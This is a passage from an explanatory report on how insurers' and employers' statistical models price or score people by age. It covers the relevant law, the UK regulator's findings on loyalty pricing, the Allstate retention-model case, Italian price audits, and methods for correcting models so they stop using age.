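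The EU's directive on age discrimination covers only employment, so each member state decides whether insurers may use age. In 2008 the European Commission proposed banning age discrimination in goods and services, but the proposal needed every member government's agreement and stalled for years. Even that proposal would have let countries permit proportionate differences in treatment by age, based on actuarial data.

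The EU's ban on pricing by gender comes from a 2004 directive, which Charpentier and colleagues cite. The directive let countries make an exception where data supported one, until the EU's Court of Justice struck this down in 2011. Predictive power alone can't explain why the EU forbids pricing by gender but tolerates pricing by age. In NHTSA's figures for American drivers, the ratio between men and women aged 15 to 20 is 2.8 to 1, and the ratio between all drivers of that age and those over 65 is 2.5 to 1.

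Canada's leading case is *Zurich Insurance v. Ontario*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1992. Michael Bates, a young single man, complained in 1983 that Zurich charged him more than a young single woman with the same driving record, and more than drivers over 25. The majority ruled for the insurer, according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Case summaries*.

Ontario's Human Rights Code lets insurers distinguish by age, sex and marital status if they have reasonable and bona fide grounds. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human rights issues in insurance* explains how the Supreme Court of Canada applied this test to Zurich Insurance. A practice was bona fide if the insurer adopted it honestly, in the interests of sound and accepted business practice, and not to defeat people's rights under the Code. Nobody disputed Zurich's good faith, so the Court had to decide whether the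 practice was reasonable. The majority held that it had to be based on sound insurance practice and have no practical alternative, so a statistical link between age and claims was not enough by itself. Zurich won because the industry did not yet have the data to price in another way.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission reads the Court's judgment as allowing insurers to keep using age and marital status, but not indefinitely. The Commission's *Consultation report* urges the industry to move away from such factors. The defence is still in the Code. Its weakness is that an insurer that never collects better data can keep claiming it has no alternative, unless a court or regulator asks why it hasn't looked for one.

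### A test for an age factor

These laws and the definition of actuarial fairness suggest what an insurer should have to show before it calls an age factor risk-based:

1. Recent, reliable data on the same kind of cover show that claims differ between the age groups.
2. The difference remains after the insurer allows for the other factors in the price, such as mileage and driving record.
3. The difference in premiums is no larger than the difference in expected costs.
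4. No practical alternative would predict claims about as well without using age.

British law asks for something close to the first, and the Zurich judgment adds the last.

An insurer could probably justify charging the 72-year-old driver somewhat more than at age 67, but not more than a typical 20-year-old. The size of the increase depends on which other factors the insurer uses to set the price. Because older people drive less, their claims per policy already reflect low mileage. If the insurer bases its age factor on those claims and then adds a low-mileage discount, it counts low mileage twice and charges too little.

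The third condition can fail because of how insurers calculate premiums. ORCAA's *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a study of insurers' rate filings in Illinois, describes premiums calculated by multiplying a series of factors. Suppose two customers have expected claims of 100 and 300, and each policy costs 50 to administer. Prices of 150 and 350 would cover these costs. If an insurer correctly estimates an age factor of 3 for claims but applies it to the whole premium, it charges the second customer 450.

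An age factor that passes the test is risk-based, but a factor for sex could often pass too, and the EU still forbids it. People who accept the same claims data can disagree about whether a customer with expected claims of 300 should pay 300 or 200. Some think people should bear the cost of their own risks, while others think society should share the costs of growing old or learning to drive. The effect of sharing these costs depends on the type of insurance. In voluntary life insurance, charging all ages the same price could drive out many of the young people whose premiums would fund the subsidy. In compulsory motor insurance, most low-risk drivers have to stay insured, so a legislature can choose either approach and still have a working market.

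## How can insurers' models charge for age beyond the risk?

An insurer can use a model to identify customers who are unlikely to switch to a competitor and add more profit to their premiums. Older customers have often stayed with one insurer for years, so this can raise their premiums even when their expected claims are no higher than anyone else's. The clearest evidence comes from Britain, where the regulator compared premiums with insurers' own claims forecasts and found that long-standing customers paid more for the same risk. It banned the practice in 2022.

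### Claims, costs and margin

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, launched a study of home and motor insurance prices in 2018. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) divides a premium into three parts:

premium = expected claims + costs + margin.

The actuarially fair premium equals expected claims. Costs include running the business and finding customers. The margin is what remains for the insurer, and it can be negative when a firm sells below cost to attract a new customer.

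Age can affect expected claims, which the previous section covered, as well as costs and the insurer's margin. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, an FCA paper, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out that customers who phone cost more to serve than those who go online, and that older people are more likely to phone. An insurer that charges for those calls passes on a real cost, but charging everyone over 70 for them would be statistical discrimination. A higher margin for older people is the hardest to defend, since neither claims nor costs explain it.

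Only one firm in the FCA's sample applied the same margin to all its business. The others varied the margin between customers, using pricing models with from under 50 to over 400 factors. Firms used some of these factors, including the policyholder's age, both to forecast claims and to set the margin.

### How price optimisation works

Price optimisation means setting prices partly by how customers are likely to respond to them. One model estimates a customer's claims. A second, called a retention model, then estimates the chance that the customer will renew at each possible price. The insurer picks the price that best serves its aim, such as profit or growth.

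Suppose the 72-year-old driver from the earlier example and a 45-year-old driver each have expected claims of £300 and cost £50 to serve. The 45-year-old compares prices every year, while the 72-year-old has renewed with the same insurer for 12 years. The insurer is choosing between renewal prices of £400 and £460, which would leave a margin of £50 or £110.

| Customer | Chance of renewing at £400 | Expected profit | Chance of renewing at £460 | Expected profit |
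|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-year-old | 80% | £40 | 30% | £33 |
| 72-year-old | 95% | £47.50 | 90% | £99 |

The insurer makes the most profit by charging the younger driver £400 and the older one £460. The extra £60 fails the third condition of the test for an age factor, because the two drivers have the same expected costs.

The retention model can produce this result without using age as an input. A customer who has renewed twelve times in a row will probably accept an increase, and is also likely to be older than a new customer. If the model did use age, two customers with identical renewal histories could pay different margins because one was older, which would be disparate treatment.

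Insurers can also use age to protect customers. Most firms in the FCA's study had added safeguards for potentially vulnerable customers. Some capped the age or the number of years with the insurer that their optimisation models could take into account, and others stopped optimising prices for customers over a certain age.

### What the British data showed

The FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 insurers and intermediaries, covering more than two million home policies and nearly four million motor policies. The records included each policy's expected claims, so the FCA could compare the prices of customers with the same risk. It calculated

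customer margin = (premium − expected claims) / premium.

This measure includes the insurer's costs and profit. In the example above, it is 25% for the 45-year-old and 35% for the 72-year-old.

After allowing for other characteristics, the FCA found that motor customers who had stayed more than ten years had a customer margin about 25 percentage points higher than new customers. In home insurance the difference was 32 points. A customer with expected claims of £300 would pay £333 at a 10% margin and £462 at a 35% margin. The FCA estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk.

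People over 65 made up a larger share of the customers on whom insurers earned high margins, especially in home insurance. But when the FCA compared customers who had been with their insurer for the same length of time, it found no consistent evidence that margins were higher on older customers. In motor insurance, it found signs that margins were higher on younger drivers.

So the firms seem to have charged mainly for loyalty, and age mattered because older customers had had more time to renew. The higher prices could still harm older people. Comparing only customers with equally long histories leaves out the main way age raised premiums, just as comparing applicants with the same graduation year hides age differences in hiring. But a rule against using age in retention models would have done little by itself, since the insurers could still have used the number of renewals.

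One argument for letting insurers do this is that higher margins on loyal customers paid for discounts to new ones. Long-standing customers may have had such a discount when they joined. The FCA also found no evidence that insurers' overall profits were excessive. In its survey, about 80% of respondents thought it fair that people who shop around save money. But 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a comparable new customer.

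These answers are compatible if what matters is whether customers know that staying with their insurer costs them money. The FCA argues that charging different margins can strengthen competition when customers knowingly choose whether to shop around, and weaken it when they don't realise their renewal price is poor. Its *General insurance pricing practices market study*, which summarises the final findings from 2020, concludes that many customers paying very high prices mistakenly believed their insurer's price was competitive.

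### The 2022 ban and its results

Since January 2022, British home and motor insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer a higher price than they would quote an equivalent new customer. Chan and colleagues evaluated the ban using records from 16 home and 13 motor insurers, covering roughly a tenth of each firm's customers between 2019 and early 2024.

| Average price | Before the ban | After the ban |
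|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers almost halved. In motor insurance, the extra amount that new customers paid grew from £21 to £109. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because existing motor customers tend to be lower risks and had previously paid nearly as much as new ones.

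Prices also rose because of inflation, so comparing average prices before and after the ban can't isolate its effect. Chan and colleagues therefore compared groups of policies whose prices had risen steeply with each renewal before the ban with groups whose prices had risen little or not at all. If the ban lowered prices, the policies with steep increases should have become cheaper relative to the others. They estimate that the ban reduced the average motor premium by £6.63, which would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. In home insurance, they found no statistically significant effect on average prices.

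Insurers could also have responded by selling worse cover. Chan and colleagues found no drop in the number of features in standard policies, but Fairer Finance, a British consumer group, disputes their conclusion. It points to research cited in the evaluation that found the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled.

The evaluation presents no results for subgroups, so it does not show how much older customers gained. The ban also addresses loyalty rather than age. An insurer could quote every 72-year-old £460 and every 45-year-old with the same expected costs £400, whether new or renewing, and still comply with the renewal rule. Chan and colleagues note that insurers may still apply different margins to different groups of customers. Other FCA rules, which require products to offer fair value and firms to deliver good outcomes, might prevent such pricing, and competition might too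 if the 72-year-old compared quotes.

### Allstate's pricing plan in Maryland

American insurers have used similar methods. In a 2013 survey of 73 executives and pricing specialists at large insurers in the United States and Canada, 45% reported using price optimisation. One plan became public in unusual detail after Maryland's regulator asked Allstate, a large insurer, for more information about a proposed change to its motor premiums. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, and the magazine Consumer Reports analysed the resulting records, which covered 92,722 policies.

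Allstate's new risk model indicated that many of its existing premiums were wrong. The company proposed to adjust them gradually, using a factor based partly on retention models. The customer's age and the age of the youngest driver were inputs to the model that predicted renewals. The records gave three prices for each policy: the current premium, the premium the new risk model indicated, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge.

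More than half the customers were due a reduction, but none would have received more than 0.5%. Most customers due an increase would have paid up to 5% more. Another 1,831 customers, all of whom already paid at least $1,883.97 for six months, would have paid 9.5% to 20% more.

People aged 41 to 62 were overrepresented among those facing the large increases. About 71% of customers aged 63 and over were due a reduction, with a median of $163.79, but they would have received a median reduction of $1.64.

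These figures show that the plan would have affected age groups differently, but age probably wasn't the deciding factor. The Markup found that the size of an increase depended mostly on how much a customer already paid, and middle-aged customers had the highest median premiums. For two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County, premiums would have had to rise by about $1,166 each to match their risk. The Markup reports that the one paying $3,611 would have paid $706 more, and the one paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more. The older customers would have lost their reductions because of a limit that applied to everyone, and they were more likely than others to be paying too much already.

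Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistical analysis. Its spokesperson said its rating plans complied with state law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". She also called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because Allstate never used the plan. Avoiding disruption is a reasonable argument for spreading out increases but a weak one for withholding reductions, since few customers would leave because their premium fell.

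Maryland's regulator rejected the plan in 2014 as discriminatory, although Allstate says it withdrew the filing. The Markup found retention models in Allstate's plans in ten other states, but without customer records it could not tell whether they worked the same way. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) describes later allegations by California's insurance department and a consumer group. A separate California class action ended in a $25 million settlement, according to the law firm Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024).

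### Testing prices from outside in Italy

Researchers without access to an insurer's records can request quotes for invented customers. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues did this on a popular price comparison website for *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). They changed one fact about a driver at a time, and repeated some requests unchanged to measure how much prices varied for other reasons. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that they used about 2,000 driver profiles and obtained quotes from nine companies in 2020.

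In the audit, which was mainly about birthplace and gender, Fabris and colleagues found that a driver born in Laos might pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The invented drivers were 18, 25 or 32, and a poster by the same team lists age among the factors that strongly influence the price. Being younger also meant seeing fewer quotes, and so having less chance of finding an insurer with a low margin.

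Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries (*Testing software for non-discrimination*, 2025). The cheapest quote for a 25-year-old was typically €64 higher than for a 32-year-old with the same details, including the same claims class. For the average of the five cheapest quotes, the median gap was €211. Only 1% of these pairs had prices within €5 of each other, compared with 98% of pairs in which the age was also the same, so chance can't explain the difference. The number of quotes no longer differed noticeably by age, but this audit didn't include 18-year-olds.

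Education also affected prices. The median gap between drivers with no qualifications and drivers with a master's degree was €99 on the five cheapest quotes. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education may be a proxy for age, since younger people are considered more likely to have accidents, but they did not test this.

Neither audit can show whether insurers charged young drivers beyond their risk. Drivers aged 25 may well cost €64 more to insure than drivers aged 32, and a quote doesn't reveal the claims forecast behind it. The audits also tested nobody over 32. To find a hidden margin for age, an auditor needs both the premium and the insurer's own estimate of claims for the same customer, as the FCA had.

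### Would biological age be fairer?

Some researchers and companies propose replacing or supplementing calendar age with biological age, an estimate of how far a person's body has aged. One way to measure it is with an epigenetic clock, a statistical formula that estimates age from a sample of cells. It uses the pattern of chemical tags on DNA, called methyl groups, which changes over a lifetime. If a 45-year-old's pattern is typical of a 51-year-old, the person has an age acceleration of six years.

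In the AMA Journal of Ethics article *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*, Rud and Uberoi (2025) explain that age acceleration helps predict illness and death about as well as mental health or health behaviours do. Insurers could therefore use it to set life or health premiums, much as they use smoking. Rud and Uberoi write that insurers have "embraced" tests of age acceleration, but they name no insurer that sets premiums with them. They cite a 2020 white paper on applying the technology to life insurance and a study of how the clocks relate to social and economic status, which are evidence of interest in the tests but not of widespread use.

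Pricing by biological age is attractive because a healthy 72-year-old could pay less than an unhealthy one. But the insurer would still charge each person the average cost of people with the same biological age, which is statistical discrimination with a different grouping. Biological age also rises with calendar age, so most older people would still pay more than most younger people.

Measurement error can make the new price less accurate for some people than the old one. In the US death rates given earlier, a man's risk of dying within a year rises from 0.39% at 45 to 1.13% at 60, or about 7% for each year of age. If an extra year of biological age has the same effect, a 45-year-old man whose reading is 51 would pay about $600 for $100,000 of cover instead of $393. But if half the variation in age acceleration readings is measurement error, people with that reading have aged by only three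 extra years on average, and the fair premium is about $486. An insurer that ignored this error would overcharge them by $114 and undercharge people with low readings.

Rud and Uberoi also object that age acceleration is partly inherited, and that stress, poor housing and limited access to health care can increase it. Some racial and economic groups are more affected by these conditions, so they could face higher premiums for reasons outside their control. Rud and Uberoi call this proxy discrimination. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, discussed earlier, it would count only if the reading were useful partly because it stood in for race or another protected trait. If the reading measured damage to health directly, the higher premium would reflect a real risk, and the objection would be that people should not have to pay for harm that others did to them.

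A reading of a person's biological age also gives information about their relatives. An insurer that learned of a parent's rapid ageing could raise the premiums of the children, who never agreed to a test. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 requires anyone who uses a person's genetic test results to first get written consent, but only from the person tested. It is unclear whether the Act covers epigenetic clocks, and it would not cover newer tests that estimate age from proteins.

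Consent gives weak protection when healthy people gain by sharing their results. Suppose three customers have fair premiums of 300, 400 and 500, but each pays 400. If the healthiest shares a reading and pays 300 instead, the other two must pay 450 each to cover their claims. The middle customer then saves 50 by sharing too, which leaves the last one paying 500 without having agreed to share anything.

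### What insurance supervisors check

American regulators addressed price optimisation before artificial intelligence. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, suggested in a 2015 paper that states treat it as unfair discrimination to adjust an individual's price for their likelihood of renewing. By 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had publicly prohibited price optimisation. These rules protect older customers indirectly, because they forbid charging any customer more for loyalty.

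Enforcing the rules is harder. The Markup quotes the NAIC as acknowledging that regulators lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' models independently. New Mexico's regulator had approved an Allstate filing without review and did not know whether it contained a retention model. Allstate argued that Georgia's regulator should approve the company's algorithm because the state had already approved each variable in it, but Georgia rejected the plan. Regulators who approve each variable separately can't tell whether an insurer uses age to forecast claims or to find customers who will tolerate a price increase.

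In August 2020 the NAIC adopted principles for artificial intelligence that hold insurers accountable for the effects of their systems (Filabi and Duffy, *AI, Ethics and Life Insurance*, 2021). In December 2023 it issued a model bulletin that individual states can adopt. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, test their models for errors and unfair discrimination, and check models bought from vendors. The bulletin relies on each state's existing law to define unfair discrimination, so the protection for age varies. Arkansas officials told The Markup that their law did not prohibit retention models, because the only groupings of customers it bans are those by race, colour, creed or national origin.

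Colorado went further with a 2021 law on insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories and shopping habits, and of algorithms that use it. The law covers race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression, but not age. The state's first detailed rules, in 2023, required life insurers to document and oversee their models. The state extended the rules to private motor and health insurance in 2025.

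Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination would fit this problem well if its list of protected groups included age. It covers a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group that goes beyond what losses and underwriting costs can reasonably explain. Charging an older driver £60 more than a younger one with the same expected costs would be a clear example.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion on AI in August 2025, addressed to national supervisors. It mainly covers uses that the EU AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as motor pricing. EIOPA expects insurers to match their safeguards to the risk a system poses, manage bias in their data, keep records, explain results and have people oversee the system. The opinion interprets existing law and adds no protected traits, so whether a motor insurer may use age still depends on the member state.

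Most of these rules concern how an insurer manages its models. Britain's FCA also monitors the results by requiring insurers to report pricing data according to how long customers have stayed. Chan and colleagues report that the FCA investigates suspicious patterns, and that most of the breaches it found came from technical errors. A supervisor could similarly look for age-related margins by having insurers report premiums, expected claims and costs to serve for each age group.

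## Can a model be corrected so that it stops using age?

A developer can correct a model so that other facts about a person no longer stand in for age. This requires data on people's ages, because the developer has to measure the effect of age before removing it. Average scores can still differ between age groups after the correction, and it can't repair every distortion that past discrimination left in the records.

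### Training with age and averaging it out

Deleting age from a model's inputs moves age's effect onto features such as experience, as the earlier calculation showed. If the developer keeps age in the training data, the model can attribute that effect to age instead. But the finished model must then ignore each customer's real age, or it would charge people directly for being old. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting the customer's claims at every possible age and averaging the predictions.

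Suppose old customers have expected claims of 200 and young customers 100, and half of all customers are old. Having a landline telephone makes no difference to a person's claims, but 80% of customers with a landline are old. An age-blind model learns the average claims of landline customers:

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180.

The corrected price uses the age mix of all customers:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150.

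In general, if m(x, a) is the predicted claims of someone with features x and age a, then

age-blind price = sum over ages of m(x, a) × Pr(a | x),

corrected price = sum over ages of m(x, a) × Pr(a).

Pr(a | x) is the proportion of people with features x who are of age a. The age-blind model uses this proportion, so it in effect estimates a customer's age from the landline. The corrected price instead uses Pr(a), the proportion of the whole population who are of age a. Pr(a) is the same whatever the customer's features, so the corrected price doesn't depend on an estimate of the customer's age. Lindholm and colleagues call this a discrimination-free price.

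Their example uses invented data in which women make more claims than men and are also more likely to smoke. Among people of the same sex, smokers claim only 5% to 13% more often than non-smokers. A model that ignores sex would charge smokers 30% more, because most of them are women. The corrected price is about 9% higher for smokers, which reflects the effect of smoking itself but not the link between smoking and sex.

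Insurers already know a version of this technique. Carrier Management (2021), a trade publication, describes how differences between states, such as in liability law, can distort a national pricing model. An insurer can include the state while estimating the effects of the other features, then leave the state out when using the model. The article reports a proposal to treat race the same way.

### Who pays the difference

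Landline customers cost the insurer 180 on average but pay 150 under the corrected model. If half of all customers have a landline, only 20% of the rest can be old, so the age-blind price for those without one was 120. They now also pay 150, and the extra 30 covers the shortfall on landline customers. The average premium falls from 168 to 150 for older customers and rises from 132 to 150 for younger ones. But an older customer without a landline pays 30 more than before, because the age-blind price was based on the average cost of a mostly young group.

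Corrected prices don't always bring in exactly enough to cover claims. Suppose the feature is high blood pressure, which raises claims at any age, but more in older people. Customers with high blood pressure have expected claims of 100 if young and 200 if old, and those without it 80 and 100. With the same age mixes as before, claims average 132 per customer. The corrected prices are 150 and 90, which bring in an average of only 120. Lindholm and colleagues offer several ways to make up the shortfall of 12 per customer.

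| How the insurer covers the shortfall | Price with high blood pressure | Price without |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 150 | 90 |
| Adds 12 to every premium | 162 | 102 |
| Raises every premium by 10% | 165 | 99 |
| Calculates prices as if 70% of customers were old | 170 | 94 |

The last method collects more from customers whose claims depend heavily on age, who in this example are those with high blood pressure. None of the methods uses a customer's own age, and the data can't show which method is fairest.

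Competition could undo the correction, just as it can undo a single price for all ages. If a rival with an age-blind model offered people without a landline a price of 120 and they switched, the first insurer would be left with landline customers who pay 150 but cost 180 to insure.

The corrected price also depends on which population's age mix the insurer uses. If 70% of a company's customers were old, its corrected price for a landline customer would be 170, even with the same claims data for each age. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, distinguish an insurer's current customers from the population that a regulator may care about, such as everyone who might apply. Suppose a regulator orders a surcharge of 10 for the young and a discount of 10 for the old. These cancel out in a population that is half old, but an insurer with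 60% old customers would lose an average of 2 per customer.

### Worker profiling and job applicants

In 2011, Pope and Sydnor had published what Lindholm and colleagues call essentially the same procedure, and tested it on American data about unemployed workers. Under a 1993 law, states use a statistical profile to identify people likely to exhaust their unemployment benefits. Those people must then use services that help them find a job, as Bock-Dill explains in *Worker Profiling and Due Process*. Pope and Sydnor's method predicts better than a model without the contentious features, because it keeps what those features predict among people of the same age.

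Pope and Sydnor did not address the shortfall that can arise in insurance. The shortfall matters less for profiling, because a programme that selects the people with the highest scores would select the same people if every score rose by the same amount.

Hiring scores also serve mainly to rank people. In the earlier example, past recruiters rated applicants by the rule y = x − 0.8a, where x is experience and a is age, both measured from the average. The age-blind model gave experience a weight of 0.28. A model trained with age can learn the whole rule, and since the average of a is zero, averaging over ages leaves a score of x, which restores the full weight of 1 to experience. The three applicants, who each had one unit more experience than average, now all score 1 instead of 0.28. Applicants with less experience than average, many of them young, fall further behind.

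The method fails if the model also receives the graduation year, which in that example carried exactly the same information as age. The model might assign the whole penalty to the graduation year, and then averaging over ages would remove none of it. The developer has to delete the graduation year first.

Even when no feature exactly duplicates age, some combinations of features and age don't exist. To correct the score of an applicant with 35 years of experience, the developer needs a prediction for a 30-year-old with 35 years of experience. Lindholm and colleagues discuss the same problem for sex, using the example of a degree from a girls' college, which no man holds. A developer can drop the feature or extend the model's pattern to cases that never occur, but no data exist to check those predictions. Because experience takes years to build, this is a greater obstacle for age than for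 most other protected traits.

### Giving every age group the same scores

Charpentier and colleagues instead give every group the same distribution of scores, which statisticians call demographic parity. Their method finds a person's rank within their own age group, looks up the score at that rank in each group, and averages those scores, weighted by group size. The resulting common distribution is a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the original distributions.

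Suppose a model gives three older drivers claim probabilities of 8%, 12% and 20%, and three younger drivers 4%, 6% and 10%. After the correction, the riskiest driver in each group gets the average of 20% and 10%, which is 15%. The middle drivers get 9% and the safest 6%. Both groups now have the same scores, and the overall average is still 10%, so the insurer collects enough to cover its claims.

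Charpentier and colleagues applied this to their motor insurance data in two separate tests, one with drivers over 65 as the group and one with young drivers. (The limit for young drivers is 30 in the text but 25 in the table of results.) They used a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, and two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. The table shows what happened to a driver with an original score of 20%. The first row shows a simpler correction, which multiplies all the scores in a group by the same number.

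| Method or model | Driver over 65 | Driver of 65 or under | Young driver | Driver above the youth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rescaling | 18.9% | 20.2% | 14.8% | 21.2% |
| Logistic regression | 19.8% | 20.0% | 21.8% | 19.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 23.8% | 19.7% | 18.1% | 20.3% |
| Random forest | 12.5% | 21.3% | 9.9% | 21.3% |

If a model gives a driver over 65 a score of 20% before correction, the corrected score ranges from 12.5% to 23.8%, depending on the model. Each model may give 20% to different people, so these scores may not belong to the same driver. Still, an insurer's choice of model could matter more to an older customer than the decision to correct it.

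The correction can also raise the scores of people in the group it is supposed to protect. With logistic regression, a young driver's score of 5% fell to 3.6%, but a score of 20% rose to 21.8%. A score of 20% ranked high among young drivers, and drivers above the youth limit at the same rank in their own group had higher scores.

In hiring, demographic parity would give all age groups the same selection rate at any threshold, so the adverse impact ratio would be 1. In insurance, it would remove price differences that reflect risk along with those caused by proxies for age. In life insurance, for example, the average premium for equal cover would be the same for 30-year-olds as for 60-year-olds, despite their very different death rates.

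The discrimination-free price has a narrower aim, which is to charge people with the same features the same price, whatever their ages. Older people still pay more on average if more of them have high blood pressure. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) construct a case in which one permitted feature determines a person's average claims, another determines how much the claims vary, and the protected trait adds no further information. A price based on the first feature involves no proxy discrimination, but it fails demographic parity and two other popular fairness criteria because the protected trait correlates with both features.

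They object that demographic parity would treat insurers inconsistently. An insurer whose older customers happened to have more of the first feature couldn't use that feature, while a competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could. The first insurer would have to charge everyone the same price, although neither insurer had used age or a stand-in for it.

### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

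The other two criteria concern how scores relate to outcomes. One requires a score to mean the same thing in each age group, which implies that scores are calibrated separately for each group. The other requires equal error rates across groups. When outcomes differ by age, a model generally can't satisfy both.

Suppose an employer predicts each applicant's chance of leaving within a year. Every applicant scores either 20% or 60%, and the employer rejects those who score 60%. Both scores are calibrated in both age groups, but a larger share of the older applicants score 60%.

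| | 100 older applicants | 100 younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave within a year | 40 | 30 |
| Score 60% (rejected) | 50, of whom 30 would leave | 25, of whom 15 would leave |
| Score 20% (accepted) | 50, of whom 10 would leave | 75, of whom 15 would leave |
| Rejected among those who would stay | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Accepted among those who would leave | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

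Among applicants who would have stayed, older ones are more than twice as likely to be rejected as younger ones. The employer could equalise the error rates by rejecting more younger applicants, until it turned away a third of the younger applicants who would stay and three quarters of those who would leave. But then 49% of the rejected younger applicants would have left, compared with 60% of the rejected older ones, so a rejection would no longer predict leaving equally well for both groups.

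Calibrated scores and equal error rates conflict unless older and younger workers leave their jobs at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. When they conflict, someone has to decide which criterion matters more. An older applicant who intends to stay has reason to prefer equal error rates, while an employer that wants to know how likely each applicant is to leave will prefer calibrated scores.

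Insurance has a similar conflict. Hansen and colleagues prove that once an insurer's price classes reach a certain similarity in their mix of protected groups, making them more alike means charging some customers more or less than their own risk would justify. They also find that two ways of dividing customers can score equally well on this similarity, yet one may require much larger departures from risk-based prices to reach the same result for each group.

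### Missing ages, poor predictions and biased labels

Both corrections need age data. Lindholm and colleagues see a privacy problem because an insurer has to collect data on the traits it is not supposed to use. For age, this is often a small obstacle because insurers commonly ask for a date of birth. An employer that stopped asking for one to avoid discrimination would have to start asking again, and recruiters might then see it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses cases where an insurer has only a privacy-protected version of the sensitive data.

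The averaging method also needs accurate predictions at every age, and including age in the model doesn't guarantee them. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. Adding age group and sex cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. This can happen when a model adds one fixed amount for being older and another for being female, while the real effect of age differs between men and women. A developer can check for such increases by training a second model without age and comparing the two models' errors in each group.

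Bias in the labels can survive the correction. Averaging removed the recruiters' penalty in the hiring example because the penalty depended directly on age. Suppose recruiters also took half a point off for any gap between jobs, whatever the applicant's age. The model would learn to deduct half a point for the gap, and averaging over ages would leave that deduction in place. The 58-year-old bookkeeper would still lose half a point for a gap that began with a redundancy and may have lasted longer because other employers discriminated by age. Lindholm and colleagues say that their method is not meant to correct historical or current injustices.

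The results also depend on the age bands. If a developer records only whether people are over 50, the model can still use experience to distinguish a 52-year-old from a 64-year-old. Matching distributions can also make scores jump at the boundary between bands. In the random forest results above, a driver with an original score of 20% would have a corrected score of 21.3% at 65 and 12.5% at 66. If every claim cost €3,000, the fair premium would drop from about €638 to €376 on the driver's 66th birthday. Narrower bands would make the jumps smaller but leave less data in each band.

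### Could the correction itself be illegal?

A correction that uses age might look like disparate treatment, though the American debate has mostly concerned race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, describe a mainstream legal view that putting race into a predictive model is probably unconstitutional, and that using features correlated with race is suspect too. They reply that excluding every such feature is unworkable because nearly all inputs correlate with race. They propose two corrections that use race to remove its direct and proxy effects, and argue that these respect the constitutional principle better than a model that ignores race. On data from New York City's courts, either correction would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained before trial, compared with commonly used models.

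Pennsylvania's sentencing commission set a practical precedent when it developed a tool to predict reoffending. It controlled for race and county in its analysis but left both out of the final risk scale.

The Supreme Court has since ruled against university admissions programmes that take race into account. *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) suggests that a colour-blind correction could still be lawful, but cautions that implementing it requires information about the underlying groups. A court would therefore have to decide whether the law forbids using a protected trait to build a model or only to make decisions about people.

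After averaging, the model doesn't need an applicant's age to score them, and two people who differ only in age get the same score. Matching distributions requires each person's age at scoring, and it can give different scores to a 65-year-old and a 66-year-old who are otherwise identical. An insurer that applied this method to sex would break the EU's ban on pricing by gender.

The constitutional objection is weaker for age, since American courts apply only a lenient test to age rules, as in Murgia's case. Employment statutes matter more. Under the US federal age law, a 30-year-old who lost a job interview because an employer had raised older applicants' scores would be too young to have a claim. In the EU, the employer would have to justify the adjustment.

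## Does fitting a model only to population statistics prevent individual scoring?

Fitting a model only to population statistics keeps personal records out of the fitting process, but it doesn't prevent individual scoring. Anyone who has the finished model can enter one person's details and get a score. That score may be inaccurate for that person, and nobody can tell how inaccurate without individual records.

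Maass and Janzen rely partly on this safeguard in their study of bricklayers. In their checklist for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they name age discrimination in hiring and insurance pricing as a risk of their work. They respond with the three safeguards introduced earlier: calibrating only to aggregate data, using invented people and offering no interface for individual predictions. They mark the next item, on safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse, as not applicable because the simulator "poses no direct misuse risk".

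The two answers are compatible if "direct" misuse means using the simulator exactly as released. But an employer could also copy an equation from the paper and apply it to job applicants, and this indirect misuse would be no better for the applicants.

### What aggregate-only calibration protects

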